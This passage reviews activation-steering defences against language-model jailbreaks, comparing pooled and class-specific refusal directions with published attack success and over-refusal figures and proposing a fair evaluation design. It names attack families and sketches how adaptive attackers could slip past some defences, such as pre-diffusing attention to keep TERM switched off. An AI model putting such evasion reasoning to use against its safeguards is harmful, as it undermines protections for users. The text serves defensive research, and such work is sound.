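AlphaSteer moves every prompt's activation along $r$, and only the distance varies. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, $\Delta$ has nearly 17 million entries, but $r$ and the 4,096 numbers in $w$ determine all of them. AlphaSteer is therefore similar to CAST and AdaSteer but better designed, with a strength that depends on the whole activation.

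One of Sheng and colleagues' baselines adds the same $r$ to every prompt, so it separates direction from control. The table gives average ASRs over seven attacks.

| Model | No defence | AlphaSteer | Same vector on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 2% | 0.6% |

The unconditional vector stopped more attacks than AlphaSteer. The largest gap was for the cipher attack on Llama, where 37% of attempts got past AlphaSteer and none got past the unconditional vector. A single refusal direction, applied strongly enough, evidently worked against all seven attacks. AlphaSteer interferes less with harmless prompts but is slightly less safe.

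### Does the strength generalise to new attacks?

A learned strength may fail on an attack that was missing from its training data, as in the example. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Beyond the Support* by training AlphaSteer on a growing list of attacks and applying it to six attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. GPTFuzz produces variations on jailbreak templates, TAP is a relative of PAIR that searches a tree of rewritten prompts, and the few-shot attack supplies examples of harmful answers. The scores come from StrongReject, a benchmark that grades how harmful and useful an answer is. Lower scores are safer.

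| Attacks in the training data | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

An attack's score drops sharply when that attack is added to the training data and changes little before then. For example, adding AutoDAN cut AutoDAN's score from 35.8 to 1.9 but PAIR's by only one point.

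Chen and colleagues conclude that supervised steering mostly memorises corrections near the attacks it has seen, which seems to strongly support class-specific corrections. But if they kept the refusal vector fixed, as the original method does, every row used the same direction, and only $w$, which determines how strongly the defence responds, changed. PAIR prompts probably got through because the defence barely steered them. If so, training on examples of PAIR would help by teaching the defence to recognise the attack, but a new direction would not. Adding $r$ at full strength to the same PAIR prompts would show whether the existing direction is enough.

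### A better vector from sparse features

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, try to improve the vector itself. Their defence, CC-Delta, uses a sparse autoencoder to re-express each activation as a list $z$ of at least 65,000 features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. For each pair of a plain request and its jailbroken version, they compare only the $T$ tokens of the request, which appear in both prompts:

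$$d^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^{(i)} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde z_t^{(i)}$$

Here $\tilde z_t$ denotes the features of the same token inside the jailbreak. The comparison excludes the wrapper's tokens, which removes one source of irrelevant similarity between attack classes. The wrapper still affects the request's tokens through attention, but only if it comes before them, so the method would learn almost nothing from a suffix placed after the request.

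Next, Assogba and colleagues discard features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect the template rather than the jailbreak. They also discard features that did not change in one direction with statistical reliability. They rank the rest by the size of the median change relative to its spread and keep the top $n$. Effective defences needed tens to hundreds of features.

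While the model runs, the defence shifts those features by their average change $\Delta$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, and converts the result back into an activation. The conversion is linear apart from a constant that cancels, so the whole procedure reduces to

$$h' = h + v, \qquad v = \alpha\, W (m \odot \Delta)$$

where $W$ is the autoencoder's decoding matrix and $m$ is 1 for the chosen features and 0 for the others. The vector $v$ is the same for every prompt. For all its machinery, CC-Delta is a pooled direction and does not adapt to the input at all.

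Assogba and colleagues therefore compared their method with ordinary mean-difference steering using two pooled directions, both computed from the same 2,020 pairs. The pairs covered two role plays, two versions of developer mode and the Wikipedia article. The held-out classes were examples in JSON, payload splitting and five kinds of persuasion written by another model. The ordinary vector, which they call dense because it uses every coordinate, was the mean difference over all prompt tokens, and they applied it at the same layer.

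The sparse vector gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness on the held-out classes for all four models, but on Gemma 2 9B the dense vector did better on the known classes. The dense vector is an average, and it can evidently fit the attacks it was computed from well and still transfer poorly to other classes.

The gap was often wider for PAIR, which rewrites its prompt repeatedly in response to the model's answers. The table gives safety scores out of 100, calculated as 100 minus the average StrongReject score. For each vector, it uses the setting with the highest safety score among those that lowered scores for a knowledge exam, instruction following and fluency by no more than 25 points each.

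| Model | No defence | Dense mean difference | Sparse vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

A loss of 25 points is large. When the loss was limited to 10 points, the sparse vector reached only 25 to 36 and the dense one 18 to 24, so neither gave much protection against PAIR at a loss most developers would accept.

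The main fault of the dense average seems to be that it keeps too much, rather than that it loses useful information. Both vectors average over the same classes, so any cancellation between class remainders affects both, yet the one that discards most features transfers better. Assogba and colleagues tested their method on Llama by removing its parts one at a time. Comparing all tokens instead of only the request's tokens made the trade-off worse, and so did ranking features by size alone. Making both changes leaves something close to an ordinary mean difference, and the model became safe but nearly useless. This fits the earlier worry that much of what jailbreak vectors share comes from the wrapper.

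When the dense mean difference was restricted to the request's tokens, however, even stronger steering did not improve safety. Assogba and colleagues suspect that the dense vector needs information from the jailbreak's other tokens. If so, those wrapper tokens carry both the useful signal and much of the noise, and the dense average cannot separate them.

The sparse vector had some advantages in the comparison unrelated to its direction. It has two settings to tune, the number of features and the strength, whereas the dense vector has only the strength. Choosing each method's best result within each limit favours the method with more combinations to try. On Llama, the dense vector's performance also jumped abruptly between strengths, and the same strength was best under both the 10-point and the 25-point limit. Testing more strengths might have narrowed the gap between 18 and 67, but probably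 wouldn't have closed it.

Extra parameters alone don't explain the result. Assogba and colleagues also tested linear activation transport, a dense method that fits a scale and shift for each coordinate across the model's layers, so its correction varies with the input. It did worse than the single dense vector on the held-out classes.

It is less clear what the chosen features represent. In Llama, all 25 of the highest-ranked features were weaker in the jailbroken prompts, and only six were active there at all. This suggests that jailbreaks mostly suppress something that the plain request activates. But automatic descriptions of the features mention freedom of speech, music artists and health-conscious drinks. The top few features also all have an average activation of around 11 on plain requests, which would be odd if each stood for a separate concept. Position in the prompt could be a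 common cause, because the request comes first in the plain prompt and later in the jailbroken one. Matching the tokens doesn't control for position.

### Training on simulated attacks

Chen and colleagues deal with unseen attacks by training their defence without any jailbreaks. They simulate the activations that jailbreaks might cause by adding a vector $v$ at an early layer and measuring the shift $\Delta h_t(v)$ at a later layer $t$. A search looks for a set of vectors that each cause a large shift in a consistent direction $u$ across many prompts:

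$$\max_{U,V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u^{\top} \Delta h_t(v)\big] - \lambda\big(\lVert U^{\top}U - I\rVert^2 + \lVert V^{\top}V - I\rVert^2\big)$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ hold the directions $u$ and $v$ as columns, and the penalty keeps each matrix's columns nearly at right angles to one another.

Vectors found in this way can change the language or tone of an answer, but many also make the model answer harmful requests. Of the 128 vectors in a set, an average of 62 worked on any given request to Llama 3 8B, 75 on Qwen2.5 7B and 94 on Mistral 7B. The mean cosine between the vectors in a set was only 0.03 to 0.06, though the search includes a penalty designed to keep it low. Dozens of nearly perpendicular directions can therefore stop a model from refusing, and a pooled direction would keep very little of each. Real attacks seem less varied, since Ball and colleagues measured much higher cosines.

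The correction comes from a small neural network $f$ that assigns each activation a score, with higher scores for activations typical of refusal. Steering climbs towards higher scores in several small steps:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\, \nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big)$$

If $f$ were linear, its gradient $\nabla f$ would be the same vector everywhere, and the method would reduce to ordinary steering. If $f$ is a neural network, the gradient can point in different directions in different regions. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to a separate correction for each class, but it needs no class labels.

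Chen and colleagues train the network to score refusal activations higher than all others, and to have a gradient that is close to zero at harmless activations and large at simulated jailbreaks. A penalty on gradients longer than 1 limits how far each step can move an activation. They alternate between searching for simulated jailbreaks that the defence would barely correct, because the current gradient there is small, and retraining the network on them.

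The ASR was mostly below 5% across three models and six established families of jailbreaks. Training used no real jailbreaks, so all six families were held-out classes, which makes this a harder test than the main comparisons for CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. Chen and colleagues also found that, as training went on, the simulated activations covered more of the subspace that real jailbreaks occupy, which they give as part of the reason for the improvement.

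Compared with AlphaSteer, the method has new training examples, a direction that varies with the input, far more capacity, and several steps instead of one. The headline ASR doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The AlphaSteer experiment suggests that the examples matter a great deal, because adding the right ones fixed AlphaSteer's failures without changing its direction.

### Steering without a target direction

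*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the target direction altogether. The paper plots activations from Llama 3.1 8B for seven jailbreak families alongside several sets of harmless prompts. The families spread over different areas, some overlapped with harmless prompts, and no single region cleanly contained them all.

Dang and colleagues call this finding qualitative and say the plots can't settle whether a shared safety direction exists. If refusal depends on a single late signal, attacks can produce very different activations and still respond to the same correction. The plots also compress thousands of dimensions into two or three, so attack families that overlap in a plot may be far apart in the model's full activation space.

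Their defence watches the model's attention while it writes. An attention head distributes its weight over earlier tokens, and normalised entropy measures how evenly. For weights $p_1, \dots, p_K$,

$$H(p) = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 if all the weight falls on one token and 1 if every token gets the same share. TERM averages this over the heads in one layer. It computes a baseline $H_{\text{base}}$ at the end of the prompt and then tracks the value $H_t$ over the most recent tokens of the answer:

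$$\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta$$

A positive value means that attention has become more diffuse than it was at the end of the prompt, by more than a margin $\delta$. TERM divides this value by its recent typical size, passes it through a steep threshold function and keeps a running average $C_t$ between 0 and 1. The average controls how much of the layer's own update the model keeps at the last few tokens:

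$$\omega_t = \text{clip}(1 - \beta C_t,\,-1,\,1), \qquad h'_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega_t\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}})$$

At $\omega_t = 1$ the layer works normally, at 0 it contributes nothing, and at −1 the model applies its update in reverse.

With the main settings for Llama, TERM mostly acts at full strength or not at all. Since $\beta$ is 9, it fully reverses the layer's update once $C_t$ passes 2/9, or about 0.22. At the first token of the answer, TERM divides the deviation by a multiple of the deviation's size, so only the sign matters unless the deviation is tiny. Any positive deviation therefore brings $C_t$ to about 0.5, which is enough to fully reverse the update from the first token.

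Dang and colleagues tested TERM with individual components removed. On Llama, the ASR was 62% without a defence and 3% with full TERM. When they allowed the layer's update to shrink but not to reverse, the ASR was 58%. When they instead removed the prompt baseline, the ASR was only 6%, but over-refusal rose from 1.4% to 78%. Stopping the attacks therefore depends on reversing the update, but doing so can just as easily ruin answers to harmless requests. TERM's advantage comes from selecting when to reverse it. The method learns no weights, but its users must choose a layer and about ten settings.

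The next table compares four of the defences on the six attacks the studies share. Each cell gives the average ASR, calculated from the published figures, followed by over-refusal on XSTest.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% / 7.2% | 54% / 4.0% | 65% / 16.8% |
| CAST | 34% / 6.0% | 53% / 4.8% | 61% / 16.8% |
| AdaSteer | 10% / 1.6% | 8% / 4.8% | 14% / 6.4% |
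| AlphaSteer | 8% / 8.8% | 1% / 4.4% | 1% / 20.8% |
| TERM | 3% / 1.2% | 2% / 1.2% | 11% / 5.2% |

TERM has the lowest over-refusal on all three models, while AlphaSteer stops more attacks on Gemma and slightly more on Qwen. Small differences in the table mean little. The attack success rates for CAST and AdaSteer are identical to those Zhao and colleagues had already published, so Dang and colleagues probably reused them. The rates for AlphaSteer match Sheng and colleagues' own results, from a study in which the undefended Qwen model was much easier to jailbreak.

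TERM has no target direction, but it may still work through refusal, as other defences do. Dang and colleagues computed a refusal direction afterwards, only for analysis, and compared activations with and without the intervention. The intervention turned the average activation towards refusal on prompts with optimised suffixes and away from it on harmless XSTest prompts. These angles come from a two-dimensional projection, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that different attacks and defences all act on a common refusal signal.

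TERM worked less well on other models. On Qwen3 8B, it lowered the ASR only from 33% to 32%. On Qwen3 14B, it lowered the ASR from 27% to 21% but raised over-refusal from 2.9% to 7.4%. Of all the attack prompts on the 14B model, 16% succeeded only without TERM and 9% succeeded only with it. Reversing a layer evidently disturbs the model in ways that sometimes help the attacker.

Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. TERM could be vulnerable to both, because the prompt sets the baseline and the attacker writes most of the prompt. If a prompt made the model's attention diffuse before the answer began, $\Delta H_t$ might never rise above zero, and the defence would stay off.

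## How should the two approaches be compared fairly?

A test of whether averaging over attack classes makes a steering direction worse would change only the direction, unlike the last section's comparisons of whole defences.

### One setup, six directions

The researcher uses one model, one layer and one list of harmful requests, and applies every attack class to every request, as Ball and colleagues did. The researcher then runs the same steering procedure with each of six directions. Leaving out any of the controls can lead to a particular mistake.

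| Direction | What its result shows | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over all classes | The effect of averaging | – |
| The attack's own class | How well a defence could do if it always recognised the class | Blaming averaging for attacks that no vector stops |
| Another class | What a wrong choice of class costs | Crediting the match between vector and attack when any jailbreak vector would do |
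| Pooled without the tested class | Protection against a new attack class | Taking a good fit to known attacks for general protection |
| Refusal direction | Protection without jailbreak examples | Crediting jailbreak data for what plain requests already provide |
| Random, of the same length | How many attacks any disturbance breaks | Crediting the direction for stopping fragile attacks |

A fair comparison should account for the number of examples behind each direction. Suppose there are 13 classes with 280 pairs of prompts each. A pooled direction averages all 3,640 pairs, so it is less noisy than a class-specific direction averaged from 280, and it could perform better for that reason alone. Testing a second pooled direction, built from 280 pairs spread over the 13 classes, removes this advantage. The direction from all 3,640 pairs is still worth testing because a defender with that data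 would use it.

Researchers should choose the steering layer using a separate validation set, because choosing it after seeing the test results favours whichever direction they tried at more layers. A layer that suits the pooled direction may suit some class vectors badly, so a careful study would repeat the comparison with each direction at its own best layer, trying the same number of layers for each.

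Vectors of equal length can push towards refusal by different amounts, and strengths from different methods aren't comparable. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) note in *Constitutional adapters* that refusal steering with a mean difference has no natural strength, and the best multiplier on their main model, Qwen3.5 4B, was 0.3. The researcher should therefore try a range of multipliers and compare attack success rates at the same level of over-refusal, for example where each direction makes the model refuse 5% of harmless requests.

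Dang and colleagues plot each method as a single point, with defence on one axis and over-refusal on the other. It would be better to vary the steering strength and plot a curve for each direction, because a single point can't show whether another method would reach the same point at a different strength. The curves would also test the weighted-sum model of refusal, which predicts the same curve for every direction that raises the sum.

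Leaving a class out of the pool tests generalisation only if closely related classes are left out too. Ball and colleagues' two Wikipedia attacks are almost identical, so if the pool contains one, the other is hardly unseen. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained steering vectors and other small add-ons on blocked harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but changed their approach when these add-ons generalised poorly to unseen jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in AlphaSteer. The reference value must also come from the same held-out set, as it did when Wei and colleagues tested directions from single harm categories against image jailbreaks.

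The test should include three kinds of harmless prompt: ordinary questions, questions that only sound dangerous, and harmless questions written in the format of each attack class. If all the role play in a test set is harmful, a defence that refuses every role-play prompt gets a perfect score on those prompts. JBShield's false alarms on harmless role play make this a realistic worry.

Finally, 20 attacks per class are too few to show that two directions are equally good. A direction has to stop all of about 300 attacks before researchers can be 95% confident that its true ASR is below 1%. They need roughly 2,000 attacks per direction to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 0.3% at the usual 5% significance level, though differences that small may not justify running so many attacks.

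### What an average can hide

Suppose that two defences face the same 100 requests in each of five attack classes. These invented figures show the ASR after steering.

| Attack class | Pooled direction | Class-specific directions |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 0% | 5% |
| Refusal suppression | 0% | 4% |
| Prescribed opening | 1% | 5% |
| Optimised suffix | 1% | 5% |
| Payload splitting | 18% | 6% |
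| Average | 4% | 5% |

The pooled direction has the lower average attack success rate. But an attacker who discovers payload splitting will succeed against it 18% of the time, three times the highest success rate against the class-specific defence.

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose two measures that expose such gaps. They designed them for the settings of a single attack, such as its prompt template, but the same formulas work for attack classes. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) shows how far the highest ASR lies above the mean:

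$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{highest ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{highest ASR}}$$

The measure is 0 if all variants work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. In the example, it is 0.78 for the pooled direction and 0.17 for the class-specific ones.

Union coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of requests, $\mathcal{V}$ the set of variants and $S(v)$ the requests that variant $v$ breaks, then

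$$\text{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} S(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

The table of ASRs doesn't determine the share of requests on which at least one attack class succeeds, because that depends on whether different attacks succeed on the same requests. The share must be between 18% and 20% for the pooled direction, but could be anywhere from 6% to 25% for the class-specific directions. If it is near 25%, an attacker willing to try all five classes would get more harmful answers from the class-specific defence, even though its highest ASR for any single class is much lower.

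Maple and colleagues measured both quantities on undefended models, using 100 harmful requests. They ran PAIR on Mistral 7B with each of three templates and one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The best of these nine combinations succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, which gives a VSM of 0.425. With three rounds, the three templates together succeeded on 88%. They also tested an attack that teaches the model an invented code. On Llama 3.1 8B, none of its 36 settings succeeded on more than 17% of requests, but together they succeeded on 43%.

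Both measures can mislead. The VSM depends on which weak variants a researcher includes. On Llama, 24 of the 36 settings never worked, and without them the VSM would fall from 0.84 to 0.52. The VSM can also look alarming when a defence is excellent. For example, if four classes have an ASR of 0% and a fifth has 1%, the VSM is 0.8. Adding a useless variant doesn't change union coverage, but union coverage can rise through repetition alone.

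Maple and colleagues interpret the PAIR result as a sign that the templates break different requests. Yet if the three templates had succeeded independently of one another, they would have broken

$$1 - 0.47 \times 0.45 \times 0.31 \approx 93\%$$

of requests, slightly more than the 88% observed. Running the best template three times might have had much the same effect, and that would be a useful control. For the comparison of steering directions, the simplest safeguard is to attack both defences with the same variants and the same number of attempts, and to publish the ASR for every class next to the two summary measures.

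### What a low attack success rate can cost

A steered model that refuses everything or produces only gibberish has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. In the tests reported in *FineSteer* (2026), BiPO, a method that learns one global vector, blocked nearly all the attacks but also made the models reject ordinary queries. Reports should therefore count refusals, harmful answers, useful harmless answers and broken text separately.

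The way researchers count refusals can distort a comparison too. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) scored answers mainly by searching for standard refusal phrases. On this measure, Mistral 7B refused 12% of harmful requests without steering and 62% with their best vector. When a language model judged the same answers, the figures were 52% and 88%. The phrase search missed many refusals because Mistral often refuses by calling a request illegal or unethical, and it overstated the gain from steering by 14 percentage points. For the same reason, any direction that changes the wording of refusals could seem better or worse than it is.

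Some of the most recent measurements of steering's side effects come from Lowet and Kurzeja, who compared refusal steering with small add-ons they trained on synthetic stories and advice illustrating a set of written principles. On Qwen3.5 4B, refusal steering and the strongest add-ons both raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points. A system prompt asking for safe behaviour raised them somewhat less. None of the defences lowered scores on general knowledge or mathematics much, but the trained add-ons lowered scores on coding and software tool use. A defence could therefore do well on the usual knowledge tests and still make the model worse at the work people use it for.

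The system prompt is also a sensible baseline, since it takes fewer resources than any steering vector and blocked short attacks about as well. Its advantage disappeared when Lowet and Kurzeja inserted long passages of ordinary book text between the system prompt and the attack. At some lengths, the model with the system prompt did worse than one with no defence, while refusal steering, which acts at every token, kept working. A test that uses only short prompts would miss this difference.

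### Removing the sharp part of a vector

A steering vector can fail for a reason that has little to do with attack classes. Azizi and colleagues argue that most of the problems with mean-difference vectors come from a small component that the model is extremely sensitive to. For example, a small step along one direction might make refusal slightly more likely for every prompt, while an equal step along another might make it much more likely for some prompts and much less likely for others.

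To find the sensitive directions, they measure how well a vector $v$ produces the desired behaviour by the probability of a word that typically begins such an answer, for example "I" for a refusal. The loss $L(v)$ is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over prompts. Its second derivatives form a matrix that they call the steering Hessian:

$$H = \nabla_v^2\, L(v)$$

The eigenvectors $e_1, e_2, \dots$ with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value are the directions of highest curvature, or sharp directions. Azizi and colleagues subtract the part of the vector that lies along the top $k$ of them, usually 15:

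$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (e_i^{\top} v)\, e_i$$

This removes only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, and the cleaned vector has a cosine of at least 0.97 with the original. The calculation takes under two minutes per layer on one GPU and adds no overhead when the model runs afterwards.

The cleaned vectors did better than the ordinary mean difference in all 25 conditions, which covered positive sentiment, sycophancy and refusal on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ordinary refusal vector was meant to increase refusals, but at high strength it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. The cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%.

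On Qwen, the cleaned vector also caused less over-refusal than the ordinary one. Without steering, the model wrongly refused 4% of safe prompts. At a multiplier of 1, it wrongly refused 16% with the ordinary vector and 11% with the cleaned one. At a multiplier of 2, it outright refused 53% with the ordinary vector and 6% with the cleaned one, although most answers under the cleaned vector were only partly helpful.

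The method seems to help, but why it helps is less certain. Azizi and colleagues found that steering along the sharp part alone favoured the wrong opening word on 53% to 100% of inputs. Random directions did so on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so sharp directions are not always worse than random ones by this measure. Each mean difference came from only 20 pairs of examples, so some of what the method removes may be noise that more data would have averaged out. In a further test, Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction reached 100% refusal without any cleaning.

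The finding still matters when comparing pooled and class-specific directions, because a class-specific vector may have a larger sharp part and steer erratically if it is computed from fewer examples, whatever its class. Running the test both with and without cleaning every vector in the same way would show how much of any difference comes from the sharp part. Azizi and colleagues have not applied the method to vectors computed from separate attack classes.

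### Steering vectors that weaken a model's defences

Three audits from 2026 found that steering for an unrelated or even helpful purpose can make a model easier to jailbreak.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to make four models refuse fewer harmless requests. They distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive, control specificity means here that the model still refuses plain harmful requests, and robust specificity means that it still refuses them under attack. The steered models mostly kept the first two, and their safety scores on plain harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 percentage points. But when Goyal and Daumé applied 25 jailbreak prompts to 100 harmful requests, the safety score fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. None of the twelve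 earlier steering papers and benchmarks they reviewed had tested robust specificity.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Under simple template attacks, the vectors raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. On every model except the smallest, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in its effect under one of the attacks, which makes overlap with that direction a good warning sign. Removing the part of the vector along the refusal direction reduced the effects by only about 15% to 25% on those models, so doing this doesn't make a vector safe.

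In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who wants a more useful model and has only harmless training data. They tested three models on 400 harmful requests. With no jailbreak in the prompt, a vector for compliance raised the share of harmful answers from Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. Even a vector that only encouraged answers in JSON, a data format, raised the share from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2 7B. With an automated attack that adapts to the model's answers, the ASR on Llama 2 7B rose from 77% to 95% under the compliance vector and to about 89% under the JSON vector.

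These vectors were not defences, but vectors meant to restore refusal can also weaken it. The refusal vector, for example, lowered Qwen's refusal rate. Ball and colleagues' steering tests can't rule out the same problem with jailbreak vectors, because they used only attacks that had already succeeded. A vector that stopped all of those attacks but let through others that used to fail would have had a perfect score. The comparison therefore also needs attacks that fail against the unsteered model.

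Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking each steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. For a class-specific defence, this means testing every vector separately. If there are 13 classes, each vector must be tested on attacks from all 13, because the defence will sometimes choose the wrong vector. At 300 attacks for each of the 169 pairings of vector and class, that makes 50,700 attacks, compared with 3,900 for one pooled direction. Each class vector also needs its own test on harmless prompts. If the defence can apply several vectors at once, the combinations need testing too.

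### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing with prompts developed against an undefended model probably understates the danger, because a determined attacker will keep revising them against the steered one. Lowet and Kurzeja found that refusal steering did reasonably well against automated rewriting but much less well against attacks that build up over several turns. Against these multi-turn attacks, their strongest add-ons blocked about 30 percentage points more attacks than the undefended model, over three times the improvement from refusal steering. A fair comparison would run the attack search separately against each defence, with the same number of attempts.

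One weakness of relying on a single direction is that an attacker knows what to overcome, because the method for computing the direction is public and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can estimate it. If an attack can push the activations further from refusal than the defence pushes them back, attacks of every class can exploit the same gap. However, the defender has only one vector to test, and there is no classifier for the attacker to deceive.

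If a defence adds several directions at the same layer on every input, the result is identical to adding their sum, which is a single direction. Several directions make a difference when the defence applies them at different layers or chooses among them according to the prompt. Choosing allows a better correction for each attack, but it also lets the attacker make one class look like another. JBShield works this way, and informed attackers often got past it when Derya and Sunar tested it.

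A defender could also pick a direction at random for each request, so that the attacker can't prepare for a particular one. Suppose there are five directions and a prompt gets past only one of them. A single attempt then succeeds 20% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Random choice therefore offers little protection unless the service also notices and limits repeated attempts.
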